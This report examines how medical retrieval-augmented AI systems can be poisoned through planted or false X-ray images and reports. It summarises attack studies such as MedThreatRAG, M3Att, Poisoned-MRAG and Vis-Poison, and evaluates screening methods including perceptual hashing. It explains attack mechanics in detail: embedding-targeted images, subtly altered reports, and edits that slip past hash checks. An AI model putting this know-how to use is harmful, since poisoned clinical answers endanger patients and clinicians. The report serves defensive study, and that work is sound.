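# Detecting synthetic and poisoned content in medical retrieval-augmented AI systems

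## How a medical retrieval system uses its corpus and how bad entries get in

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a computer system searches a collection, called the corpus, for material relevant to a question and gives that material to a language model, which uses it to write an answer. Each item in the corpus, such as a guideline, a passage from a paper or an X-ray filed with its radiology report, is an entry. Developers of medical AI use RAG because a language model on its own tends to hallucinate, or state things that have no basis in the image or the literature. For example, *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* tested a small, locally run model on 100 made-up consultations about the contrast agents used in scans. The model hallucinated in 8% of its answers without retrieval and in none with it.

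Retrieval makes the system's answers depend on its corpus, so someone who gets an entry into the corpus can influence the answers without changing the language model. An entry can also be wrong without anyone intending harm.

### One query, step by step

*Reducing Hallucinations of Medical Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes V-RAG, a research system that answers yes/no questions about chest X-rays. For example, a doctor might submit an X-ray and ask whether the patient has a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung).

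An encoder first turns the X-ray into an embedding, in this case a list of 512 numbers. The system has already done the same for every X-ray in the corpus, and the encoder places similar images close together. A component called the retriever then looks for the entries closest to the query. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

Here q is the embedding of the query and e that of an entry, q · e is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and ‖q‖ and ‖e‖ are their lengths. The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, with embeddings of two numbers, a query at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 against an entry at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 against an entry at (1, 0), so the first entry ranks higher. Some developers scale every embedding to length 1 beforehand, as in *Multi-task Cross-modal Learning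 for Chest X-ray Image Retrieval* (2026), so they only need to compute q · e.

Systems differ in what they compare. V-RAG compares images with images. The retrieval agent in *A Multimodal Multi-Agent Framework for Radiology Report Generation* (2025) compares the X-ray directly with the text of earlier reports, and *Multi-task Cross-modal Learning* averages the image and text embeddings of each entry into one. If a system ranks entries only by their images, an attacker can completely rewrite a report without changing its entry's rank.

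The retriever passes on the k highest-ranked entries, called the top-k. Some systems add a second pass, in which a slower model, the reranker, scores a longer list of candidates against the query and keeps the best few. In *MOTOR* (2025), replacing a basic reranker with a new one raised accuracy on one set of X-ray questions from 50.66% to 56.34% in one comparison and from 54.78% to 58.04% in another. But a reranker scores entries for relevance and has no particular means of telling whether a relevant entry is true.

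V-RAG skips reranking and places the top five X-rays, each with its report, before the question in the prompt. Chu and colleagues tested it on 9,411 questions about MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports. Retrieval raised F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall and precision, from 0.381 to 0.721. The model answered yes much more often when it was given similar cases. Recall, the share of real findings that the model reported, rose from 0.206 to 0.920, while precision, the share of reported findings that were real, fell from 0.921 to 0.770.

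Chu and colleagues also ran the test using only the report or only the image from each entry. Reports alone gave an F1 of 0.711 and images alone 0.705, so either part of an entry can affect the answer. At k = 5, one planted image-report pair would make up a fifth of the reference material. Even an ordinary entry may make the answer worse if it fits the patient badly, which is why *RadAgents* (2025), whose corpus comes entirely from MIMIC-CXR, tracks the percentages of retrieved studies that hurt and improve the answer.

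### Which systems work this way, and who fills their corpora

The X-ray systems above are research prototypes whose corpora are fixed public datasets. The best-known products in clinical use retrieve text. OpenEvidence answers doctors' questions from curated sources and cites them. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* repeats the company's figure that over 40% of US physicians consult it daily. According to the company's account in *OpenEvidence*, the product first used free publications from US government agencies and later added licensed journals such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked 4,979 of its citations and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not check whether the cited papers support the answers, and real papers can still contain errors.

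OpenAI introduced a competing product in January 2026, according to Axios' *ChatGPT unveils new health tool for doctors* (2026). It draws on several corpora at once, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare* lists as peer-reviewed studies and guidelines, a hospital's own documents in Microsoft SharePoint and Teams, and plugins for outside reference works. Since September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), hospitals can also connect patient charts from Epic, a widely used records system. Different people add to each of these sources.

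At the Mayo Clinic, Sorin, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions*, built a corpus of 11,399 past reports on CT scans of the lung arteries. For each new scan, they retrieved the 3, 5 or 10 most similar reports and had a language model draft the radiologist's conclusion from them. Retrieval brought the drafts closer to the wording of the real conclusions, but the study did not establish that it made them more correct. The test was retrospective and used a frozen archive. A live archive would take in every report a radiologist signs, including any mistakes. A hospital that connects a shared folder extends the same trust to everyone who can edit it.

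**Literature feeds.** PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, holds over 36 million articles and gains about 2,700 a day, according to *Beyond text*. The National Library of Medicine's *Data Distribution* page offers daily files of new, revised and deleted citations, which a developer can load automatically. At five minutes a paper, a person would need 225 hours to read one day's additions. For *PHO-Agents*, a system that predicts health outcomes, domain experts screened the retrieved articles before they entered the corpus. To reduce delay, *MedDiscover* proposes continuous intake from PubMed and from preprint servers, where papers appear before peer review.

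In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team at the University of Gothenburg showed how easy it is to get false research onto a preprint server by inventing an eye condition called bixonimania and uploading two fake studies of it, as Tangermann recounts in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. Chatbots then offered bixonimania as an explanation for sore eyes, Smithsonian Magazine reported. The papers may have reached the chatbots through training data, live search or both, so this is not a clean test of RAG. But a corpus that automatically added papers from that server would have included them.

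**User contributions.** *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization* uses real doctor-patient conversations as its corpus and reports that they improved answers. In *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) examine how an attacker could exploit a corpus open to outside contributions. In their attack framework, MedThreatRAG, the attacker cannot reach the corpus directly but can submit image-report pairs through its regular updates. They simulated this setting and name no hospital that has it, so it is plausible but not documented.

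### Synthetic, poisoned and false

People often confuse synthetic, poisoned and false entries. An entry is synthetic if a generative model made all or part of it, poisoned if someone placed or altered it to make the system answer wrongly, and false if what it states is wrong. An entry can have any one of these properties without the others.

| Entry | Synthetic | Poisoned | False |
|---|---|---|---|
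| X-ray generated for teaching and declared as such | yes | no | no |
| Clinic note drafted by a model, with an invented detail | yes | no | yes |
| Genuine X-ray with a report that an attacker rewrote by hand | no | yes | yes |
| Honest paper with a programming error | no | no | yes |
| Generated X-ray, correctly described, tuned to turn up for unrelated questions | yes | yes | no |

Harmless synthetic images are already common. The teaching system in *A Multimodal AI Framework for Medical Education* retrieves real images from the published literature and also generates one to illustrate the concept a student asks about. Synthetic text is even more common. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, describe tools inside Epic that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the doctor to edit, and they warn that these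 notes can contain unsupported details. Filtering all machine-written text out of a hospital corpus would therefore remove both good and bad notes, which make up a growing part of the ordinary record.

In 2018, the medical journal *JAMA* published an honest but wrong result from a randomised trial of a programme that taught patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) to manage their illness after leaving hospital. HCPLive reported at the time that there were 0.72 acute events per patient with the programme and 1.40 with usual care. An analyst had swapped the groups while changing their labels from "1, 2" to "0, 1", and the test runs did not show the labels, according to the retraction notice quoted in FlowingData's *Study retracted after finding a mistaken recoding of the data* (2019). The corrected version, *Effect of a Hospital-Initiated Program Combining Transitional Care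 and Long-term Self-management Support* (Aboumatar, Naqibuddin and colleagues, 2019), gave the programme the higher figure, 1.4 against 0.7, which NEJM Journal Watch summarised as harm. A system that retrieved only the 2018 version would recommend the programme and cite a genuine paper from a leading journal. Searching for generator traces or signs of tampering would not flag that paper, because it contains neither.

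The last row of the table comes from one of the attacks that Zuo and colleagues designed. They generate an X-ray from a description, such as one of a normal chest, and then adjust the image until its embedding is close to those of many different clinical questions. The description can match the image and the entry still does harm, because the system retrieves it as evidence about patients it does not resemble.

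### Measuring a detector

Most detectors score each entry and flag it if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. For a made-up example, suppose a hospital runs a detector on 10,000 new entries, 100 of which are bad.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad entries | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine entries | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The detection rate is the share of bad entries that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine entries that it flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Even with these rates, only 90 of the 585 flagged entries, about 15%, are bad, because genuine entries outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag up to 135 of the 2,700 new articles PubMed adds each day.

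A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more bad entries. If it flagged only 60 bad and 99 genuine entries, the detection rate would fall to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 1%, and about 38% of the flagged entries would be bad.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen bad entry scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two bad entries score 0.9 and 0.4 and three genuine ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the bad entry scores higher in five of the six possible bad-genuine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. The AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but a hospital has to pick one threshold, and the AUROC gives little information about the false alarms at that threshold.

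All these figures also depend on what the researchers counted as bad. A 90% detection rate measured on synthetic images, for example, would not carry over to genuine X-rays with rewritten reports.

### The MedThreatRAG screening recipe

Zuo and colleagues end their paper with guidelines for keeping bad entries out. For incoming images they recommend three checks:

- perceptual hashing, which reduces an image to a short fingerprint that barely changes when someone resizes or recompresses it, so that copies are easy to find;
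- diffusion-artifact detectors, which look for traces of diffusion models, the image generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step;
- out-of-distribution filters, which flag images that differ too much from a reference set of genuine ones.

The system then either down-ranks a flagged image, which keeps it in the corpus with a lower retrieval score, or holds it for a person to review.

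None of these image checks examines the report. If an attacker leaves a genuine X-ray alone and rewrites the text beside it, the artifact detector and the out-of-distribution filter receive only an ordinary X-ray, and the hash can show at most that the image is already on file. To cover this case, Zuo and colleagues recommend fact-checking new text against medical ontologies (structured catalogues of medical concepts and how they relate), searching it for misplaced negations and scoring its consistency with a language model, with experts reviewing doubtful items. For image-report pairs, they recommend computing how well the text follows from the image and dropping pairs with a strong contradiction. They also want signed provenance logs, a quick way to restore an earlier copy of the corpus, and a veto for clinicians.

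The authors recommend these measures but did not test them. Their experiments inject bad entries and measure how much worse the answers become without any defence. The guidelines give no thresholds, no detection or false-alarm rates, and no rule for when to down-rank an image and when to hold it. The claim that the framework offers "stronger end-to-end safety within comparable latency budgets" than a rival design is therefore based on how the framework is built.

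The attack by Zuo and colleagues also gives some reason for caution about out-of-distribution filters. Each poisoned pair must stay close in meaning to a genuine one, as measured, for example, by cosine similarity between embeddings. In their plot of the embeddings, the malicious images form a separate cluster near the genuine ones, so a filter would have to place its threshold in the gap between them. Zuo and colleagues had the images needed to test such a filter but did not report doing so.

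## What injected images and reports do to the system's answers

A planted entry does harm only if the retriever ranks it in the top-k and the language model then follows it, even where the patient's image or the model's own training points to a different answer. Researchers measure the first step with the retrieval attack success rate, the share of queries whose top-k contains at least one poisoned entry. They measure the second by comparing the system's answers before and after the poisoning.

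### How far the answers fall

Zuo and colleagues poisoned the corpora behind two models that answer questions about images: LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical model, and Qwen-VL, a general-purpose one. Their questions came from MIMIC-CXR and IU-Xray, another public collection of chest X-rays and reports. Some planted entries had false reports, such as ones that denied a finding, and some had generated X-rays. The mixed attack combined the two. The table gives F1 in percent at poisoning rates of 15% and 35%.

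| Corpus | LLaVA-Med, IU-Xray | LLaVA-Med, MIMIC-CXR | Qwen-VL, IU-Xray | Qwen-VL, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 58.00 | 88.37 | 53.63 | 75.54 |
| Clean | 79.02 | 91.45 | 72.46 | 85.98 |
| 15% text | 60.40 | 92.62 | 66.80 | 80.36 |
| 15% images | 71.12 | 85.84 | 68.75 | 81.84 |
| 15% mixed | 59.26 | 80.99 | 65.24 | 78.25 |
| 35% text | 53.73 | 86.28 | 60.42 | 72.34 |
| 35% images | 67.17 | 84.22 | 64.14 | 76.54 |
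| 35% mixed | 51.36 | 74.93 | 57.35 | 68.19 |

On IU-Xray, retrieval from a clean corpus raised LLaVA-Med's F1 from 58.00 to 79.02. With 35% poisoned images, F1 fell to 67.17, so retrieval still helped. With 35% mixed poisoning, it fell to 51.36, which is worse than using no retrieval. The heaviest mixed poisoning made results worse than no retrieval in three of the four columns. False reports, which the recommended image checks would miss, did more damage than generated images in six of the eight direct comparisons.

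The body text of their paper gives a different drop, from 58.00 to 47.08, but the first number is the F1 without retrieval and the second is a precision score. One cell of the table is also doubtful. With 15% false reports on MIMIC-CXR, LLaVA-Med's precision and recall both rose slightly while its accuracy fell from 89.81% to 81.79%. That cannot happen on a fixed set of yes/no questions with the usual formulas, because higher precision and recall mean fewer wrong answers of both kinds.

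Zuo and colleagues also poisoned the retriever, the reranker and the generator (the model that writes the answer) one at a time. They concluded that the generator was the weakest part because F1 on IU-Xray fell furthest when it was poisoned, to 55.15. But the precision and recall in the same row give an F1 of 57.48, slightly above the scores for the other two parts, so the results do not clearly show which part is weakest.

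Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a less extreme case than a corpus in which a third of the entries are bad. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, they kept the share below 1% and assumed that the attacker has a sample of the collection but does not know what users will ask. Their attack, M3Att, pairs a slightly altered medical image with a subtly false report. The altered image resembles the most typical images in the collection, and because chest X-rays look so alike, it is also similar to those of many patients. In one test on IU-Xray, a poisoned entry ranked first for 32.56% of queries, and at least one appeared in the top five for 75.87%.

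Yang and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5 and LLaVA-Med, on two X-ray collections and three collections of tissue images. The models answered questions, wrote reports and classified images, using only the highest-ranked retrieved entry. Task performance fell by an average of 8.78%. This figure seems to be in percentage points rather than a relative fall, because the rows of their main table average to a loss of about 9 points.

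For questions and classification, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1:

rescaled accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

With this scoring, a model that answers 90% of yes/no questions correctly scores 80%. With the retriever SigLIP, GPT-4o's score on one set of bowel tissue images fell from 95.13% to 85.82%, while GPT-5's score on yes/no questions from IU-Xray fell only slightly, from 91.84% to 90.96%.

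The average also consists mostly of queries that the attack did not affect, because the retriever returned a genuine entry for them. When it returned a poisoned entry, GPT-4o scored 61.50% on the yes/no questions from IU-Xray, compared with 89.64% over all queries with a clean corpus and 67.36% without retrieval. On the bowel tissue images, it did no better than guessing. The affected queries may already have been harder than average, so the attack may not account for the whole gap.

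In a further test, Yang and colleagues kept the altered images but restored the genuine reports. The answers clearly improved, which suggests that the image mainly gets the entry retrieved and the text causes most of the harm.

The losses of 27.66 and 8.78 points reported in the two papers are not directly comparable. The first is the worst F1 loss for one model on one dataset, while the second is an average over many models, datasets and tasks, on a different scale. Zuo and colleagues also designed their entries around known questions. Dividing each loss by the share of poisoned entries would not make the figures comparable, because the damage depends on how many queries retrieve a poisoned entry. In the IU-Xray test, poisoned entries made up under 1% of the corpus but reached a third of the queries.

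### Subtle errors and gross ones

The false reports in M3Att contain plausible errors. Some change the severity of a finding, for example from "massive" to "moderate", or describe a normal area as suspicious. Some replace the diagnosis with one that looks similar on the image and is about as likely, such as pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) instead of viral pneumonia. Others keep the finding but change the advice, for example from an immediate CT scan to a check in six months.

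Yang and colleagues argue that such changes work better than gross errors because a language model has medical knowledge of its own. If a report names a disease that does not fit the image at all, the model may ignore or correct it. But doctors often disagree about whether a finding is moderate or severe, so the model's knowledge gives it no firm basis for rejecting the report.

The same retrieved report can change a model's answer or leave it unchanged, depending on how confident the model was beforehand. As a made-up example, suppose the report counts as 9-to-1 evidence for the wrong answer. A model that assigns 99% probability to the right answer starts at odds of 99 to 1 in its favour and ends at 11 to 1, so it still answers correctly. A model that assigns it only 60% starts at 1.5 to 1 and ends at 1 to 6, so it changes its answer. Language models do not literally do this calculation,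 but their answers can still differ in this way.

The argument is plausible, but Yang and colleagues did not directly compare subtle errors with gross ones. Their baseline was an older attack that also uses a different method to get its entries retrieved.

The best evidence on plainly false documents comes from Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, and much of it points the other way. They gave language models a health question together with one document and checked whether the answer agreed with the medical consensus. The questions came from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations. One set covered supposed treatments for COVID-19, and the other covered general health, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. These are the results for GPT-5 when the question was worded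 neutrally:

| Document given to GPT-5 | General health, % correct | COVID-19, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 86.3 |
| Helpful, written by people | 98.7 | 94.8 |
| Harmful, written by people | 43.4 | 80.2 |
| Helpful document with its facts reversed by a model | 37.1 | 82.9 |
| Written from scratch by a model to support the wrong answer | 2.6 | 31.1 |

On general health questions, a single document written to support the wrong answer made GPT-5 answer incorrectly almost every time, although it got most of these questions right on its own. Developers therefore cannot count on the model to correct a gross error in a document it is given.

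The COVID-19 results give the argument some support. Reversed facts lowered GPT-5's score on those questions by only 3.4 points. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models harder against misinformation about the pandemic than against claims such as duct tape curing warts. But GPT-5 did about equally well on the COVID-19 and general health questions without a document, so a test of its knowledge would not have predicted how well it resisted the reversed facts. The sets are also small, with 22 questions on COVID-19 and 27 on general health.

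A model that reads a false X-ray report also has the patient's own X-ray to compare it with, whereas GPT-5 in the health-document test had only the question, the document and its training. Gross errors may therefore be easier to correct in image systems, but that needs a direct test.

Subtle entries are harder to detect. A fact-checker can check a document that recommends a useless remedy against published evidence, but a report that calls a large collapsed lung "moderate" contradicts only the image beside it. Simple corpus filters left most M3Att entries in place, and two doctoral students in medicine had trouble identifying the false reports.

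### How few entries an attacker needs

An attacker who knows the question in advance can change a system's answer by planting a few image-text pairs in its database. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) attacked general-purpose systems that take a photograph and a question together. For example, the attacker could target a picture of the White House and a request to name the building, and choose Buckingham Palace as the wrong answer. The researchers planted five pairs for each targeted question, about 0.001% of a database of 481,782 pairs, and the system gave the attacker's answer in up to 98% of cases.

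The 98% came from pairs in which the image and the text do not match, and that version needs no access to the retriever. A stealthier version, in which they do match, reached 94% against the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the attacker must know the retriever in full. Liu and colleagues also tried four kinds of defence:

| Defence | Pairs whose image and text match | Pairs whose image and text do not match |
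|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | lowers the success rate | little effect |
| Removing duplicates | no effect | weakens the attack |
| Purification, which tries to strip out hidden alterations | effective, but slow and costly | limited effect |
| Changing how retrieval combines images and text | lowers the success rate, but ordinary answers get worse | lowers the success rate, but ordinary answers get worse |

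Each of the first three defences works against one version but much less well against the other, so a hospital that tested its screening on only one kind of pair could easily overestimate how well the screening works.

*MM-PoisonRAG* describes two forms of attack. The targeted form plants a false answer to a particular question and succeeded in up to 56% of cases, even when the attacker had limited access to the system. The untargeted form uses a single entry that the retriever returns for every question, and it reduced accuracy to 0%. A system that suddenly gets everything wrong would probably not stay in use for long, whereas a targeted entry affects a few questions and leaves the rest of the system working normally.

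The assumption that an attacker knows the question in advance is a strong one for X-rays, since the attacker can hardly have a future patient's image. It is more realistic for systems that search guidelines and papers, because many doctors will ask about the same drug in similar words.

### Images that carry the falsehood themselves

In the attacks so far, most of the false information is in the text. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts it only in the image. The attack edits a small part of an ordinary photograph to support a wrong answer, and the target system writes its own caption. That caption usually describes the main subject and omits the edited detail. For example, a caption for a photograph of a rooster is unlikely to mention its toes, but a question about how many toes a rooster has directs the model's attention to the feet.

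Liang and colleagues added these images to collections of 30,000 everyday photographs and tested six recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The retriever ranked the edited image first and the model gave the wrong answer in 40.16% to 65.40% of cases, depending on the model, the collection and the retrieval method. These rates count only the 4,416 edited images, out of 6,046 attempts, that passed the researchers' check. An attacker's success rate over all attempts would be lower.

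When models saw the edited image, they switched to the attacker's answer on an average of 62.4% of the questions they could answer correctly without retrieval. Prior knowledge gave some protection, but the models were still far from correcting themselves reliably. With the edited image, they gave the wrong answer to 63.3% of the easier questions and 76.4% of the harder ones.

Existing checks caught few of the images. In a sample of 180, the forgery detector TruFor blocked 7 at its default threshold, and a check of the captions for hidden instructions and false claims blocked 41. The same text check stopped every entry from one earlier attack, which relies on instructions written into the planted text.

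Liang and colleagues did not test medical images, and their results may not carry over fully. Colour changes were the most effective, with 86.9% of answers wrong once the model had the image, while changing shape, number or layout worked in only 54% to 59% of cases. X-rays are grey, and radiologists read them largely by shape and position. But a hospital corpus could contain the same kind of entry, such as an X-ray with a small nodule added or erased, beside a report vague enough to fit either version. Checking only the reports would not reveal the change.

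### When genuine entries sit beside a planted one

Most systems retrieve several entries, so a poisoned entry usually appears alongside others. Amirshahi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on general health questions. When they supplied only a document written to support the wrong answer, the model answered correctly 1.7% of the time, even though the user's wording favoured the correct answer. Adding a helpful document raised this to 39.1% or 45.0%, depending on which document came first, but that recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

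The balance between helpful and harmful passages mattered more than their order. GPT-4.1 often reached 100% accuracy when given eight helpful passages and two harmful ones, but it got 4.35% of the general health questions right when given two helpful passages and eight of the most harmful kind.

The wording of the question also affected accuracy. Without any document, GPT-4.1 answered 88.9% of the neutral general health questions correctly, but only 66.7% when the user assumed the wrong answer, for example by mentioning that a doctor had recommended the treatment. A helpful document raised accuracy in the latter case to 93.0%.

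Extra entries helped less for images. When Liang and colleagues gave the models the top three images instead of the top one, the share of wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 63.1%. The collection held everyday scenes, so the two additional photographs may have had little to do with the question. A hospital corpus with many similar cases might dilute a planted entry better, but a larger k also makes that entry more likely to be retrieved, as the rise from 32.56% to 75.87% in the IU-Xray test shows.

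### Machine-made text in the rankings, and cases outside the laboratory

Planted text is often machine-made, so it would help attackers if retrievers ranked machine-made text above human writing. One result from Amirshahi and colleagues seems to show that they do. When a reranker chose the ten best passages for each question from a mixed collection, 92% to 94% of the chosen passages came from the model-written adversarial documents. GPT-4.1 then answered only 13.0% of the neutral general health questions correctly.

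But those documents already made up 77% to 79% of the collection, and their creators had designed them to rank highly. That design, rather than machine authorship, could explain the excess. A fair test would need equal numbers of human and machine versions of the same content, with neither version designed to rank highly.

The clearest case so far outside the laboratory is bixonimania, the invented eye condition, which involved general chatbots rather than a hospital's own system. None of the six studies in this section attacked a clinical system in use, so they give no estimate of how often people attempt such attacks.

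## Perceptual hashing for copied and lightly edited images

An attacker who plants a false report in an X-ray corpus also needs an X-ray to go with it, and a copy of a real scan is the easiest to get. Perceptual hashing, the first image check that Zuo and colleagues recommend, can detect the copy if the original is on file.

### Two kinds of hash

A hash is a short code computed from a file. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, changes completely when a single pixel changes, which makes it useful for signing files. A perceptual hash changes little or not at all as long as the image looks the same. In an example from *DRPChain*, a copyright-protection scheme, adding a watermark to an image changed its cryptographic hash from a code starting 4e2bac64 to one starting fc83c778 but left its perceptual hash at 8d25f05a0fa5f0da.

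A cryptographic hash of the whole file can miss a copy even when the picture is unchanged. Hospitals usually store scans as DICOM files, which hold the patient's name alongside the pixels, so changing only the name changes the hash. Hashing only the pixels avoids this. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, compared MD5 hashes of whole files in a popular set of brain tumour MRI images and found no exact copies shared between its training and test images. Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, also used MD5 to examine a release with the same numbers of training and test images. They converted each image to greyscale, hashed only its pixels and found 114 test images identical to a training image.

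### How pHash turns an image into 64 bits

One common perceptual hash is pHash. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large collection of web images, uses it as follows:

1. Convert the image to greyscale.
2. Shrink it to 32 × 32 pixels.
3. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which describes the image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine.
4. Keep the 8 × 8 block of values for the broadest patterns.
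5. Find the median of these 64 values and write 1 for each value above it and 0 for each of the others.

If f(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel in column x and row y, both counted from 0 to 31, then the value for the pattern (u, v) is, up to a constant factor:

F(u, v) = Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) cos[(2x + 1)uπ / 64] cos[(2y + 1)vπ / 64]

F(0, 0) is the total brightness, and larger u and v represent finer patterns. Doubling the contrast doubles all 64 values and their median, so no bit changes. Brightening the whole image evenly changes only F(0, 0), which is normally already far above the median, so its bit normally stays the same.

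A program compares two hashes by counting the positions at which they differ, which gives the Hamming distance. For example, 10110010 and 10010011 differ in the third and eighth positions. If these are the last eight bits of two hashes whose other 56 bits agree, the distance is 2. Duong and colleagues treated pairs at a distance of 8 or less as possible copies, so this pair would be a possible copy. There is no standard threshold, and *A large dataset of white blood cells containing cell locations and types* set its own by trial and error.

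### Exact and recompressed copies

If someone files a copy of one patient's X-ray under another patient's name with a new report, the pHash distance between the two images is still 0 because the pixels are the same. Saving the copy with stronger JPEG compression mostly changes fine detail, which pHash discards. In the examples from *MONET*, images at distance 2 differed only in compression or minor pixel changes.

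A match shows that two entries share an image, but not which report belongs to that image. Duong and colleagues found ten pairs of copies with conflicting diagnoses. They also traced 13 images labelled as pituitary tumours to an earlier collection that had labelled them as meningiomas. They could detect this discrepancy only because they had the earlier records.

Most copied images are probably harmless. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, searched 564,885 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets and found that 64,888 had at least one duplicate. Researchers often build new datasets from old ones, so a hospital that loads several of them would get many harmless matches. An alert would be more useful if it went off only when the image matches but the patient or the report does not.

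### A genuine scan with a lesion added

Suppose an attacker adds a nodule 10 mm across to an X-ray 35 cm wide. After step 2, each pixel covers about 11 mm, so the nodule fills at most about one of the 1,024 pixels. Step 4 then keeps only the broadest patterns, which one pixel barely affects. The hash will probably stay the same or change by a few bits.

If the original is on file, the program therefore reports the edited scan as a copy, just as it would a recompressed one. A reviewer who takes it for a harmless duplicate would miss the nodule. A program that automatically keeps the newest version of each duplicate would replace the genuine scan with the edited one. Lining up the two scans and subtracting one from the other should reveal the nodule, but both this check and the hash comparison require the original.

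This argument rests on how pHash works. None of the duplicate searches described here tested scans with added lesions.

### A newly generated X-ray

A newly generated X-ray normally has no original in the corpus, so the program finds no match. This is also the correct result for a new genuine X-ray, which means the lack of a match can't distinguish the two.

Hashing can recognise a generated image only if someone has already recorded its hash. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) tested how well hashes survive editing on a million images from DiffusionDB, a collection of generated pictures. DinoHash, which computes hashes with a neural network, held up significantly better than NeuralHash, an older learned hash. But an attacker who runs a generator privately can avoid leaving any record, so a hospital would have to look for traces of the generator in the image itself.

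### Two patients in the same view

Radiographers position patients in much the same way for each standard view. Two people's chest X-rays therefore have a similar broad layout, which is the part of the image a perceptual hash keeps.

Vangala and colleagues ran a difference hash, a relative of pHash based on changes in brightness across the image, on a collection of children's chest X-rays. File and pixel comparisons had found no duplicates between the collection's 5,216 training images and 624 test images, but a 64-bit hash with a threshold of 5, a common default, matched 93% of the test images to a training image.

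If every bit were an independent coin toss, two such hashes would come within 5 bits of each other about once in 2.2 trillion pairs. The 93% figure implies at least 580 false matches in about 3.25 million pairs, or one in 5,600. The false matches occur because X-rays show similar anatomy, so calculations that treat their hashes as random codes greatly underestimate the false-match rate.

pHash might do better than the difference hash on the same images, but it has the same weakness. *MONET* shows pHash matching a bee, a bird and a coffee mug at distance 1, because each was a small object on a plain background. On more varied images, pHash can be very accurate. For *Vaccine Images on Twitter*, researchers checked 252 images that it had grouped as duplicates and found that 248 were in the right group.

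Vangala and colleagues replaced the hash with a direct comparison of pixels. They shrank each image to 64 × 64 pixels and computed the correlation between the brightness values of two images, a and b:

ρ(a, b) = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / (‖a − ā‖ ‖b − b̄‖)

Here ā and b̄ are the average brightnesses. The correlation is the cosine similarity that retrievers use, applied to pixels after subtracting the average. The typical test X-ray had a correlation of 0.90 with its closest training image, but none reached the threshold of 0.98, so the false matches disappeared. The check would still miss an added nodule, because the nodule would cover only about three of the 4,096 pixels and hardly change the correlation.

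### From 100,000 images to 5 billion pairs

A collection of n images contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100,000 images make about 5 billion pairs. If one pair of different images in a million matches by chance, the program reports about 5,000 false pairs. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need about 83 hours to check them. If the rate were one in 5,600, as it was for the children's X-rays, the program would report about 890,000 false pairs.

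A hospital has to compare all the images in its collection with each other only once. After that, it compares each new image with the 100,000 stored ones. At the same false-match rate of one in a million comparisons, each new image produces 0.1 false matches on average, so adding 500 images a day would produce about 50 false matches.

Showing that a hash is accurate enough for billions of comparisons requires a very large test. In an evaluation of *A-Tag* (2026), a file-tagging scheme, 8 of about 20 million pairs of supposedly different images fell below the threshold, a rate of 4 in 10 million. At that rate, 5 billion pairs would produce 2,000 matches. All eight were duplicates or near-duplicates already in the dataset, so the true false-match rate may be much lower. But even if a test of 20 million independent pairs found no false matches, the 95% upper confidence limit would still allow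 about 750 in 5 billion.

Kirchhoff and colleagues had about 160 billion possible pairs and used an index to find each scan's likely neighbours quickly. This saves computing time, but scans from two different patients will still match if their hashes are close.

### How many medical duplicates hashing finds

Kirchhoff and colleagues kept false matches rare by using a longer hash and a strict threshold. They shrank each scan to a 16 × 16 × 16 grid and recorded whether each point was brighter than the median, which gave a 4,096-bit hash. They counted two scans as a match if no more than 100 bits (2.4%) differed. By comparison, a threshold of 5 bits on a 64-bit hash allows 7.8% to differ.

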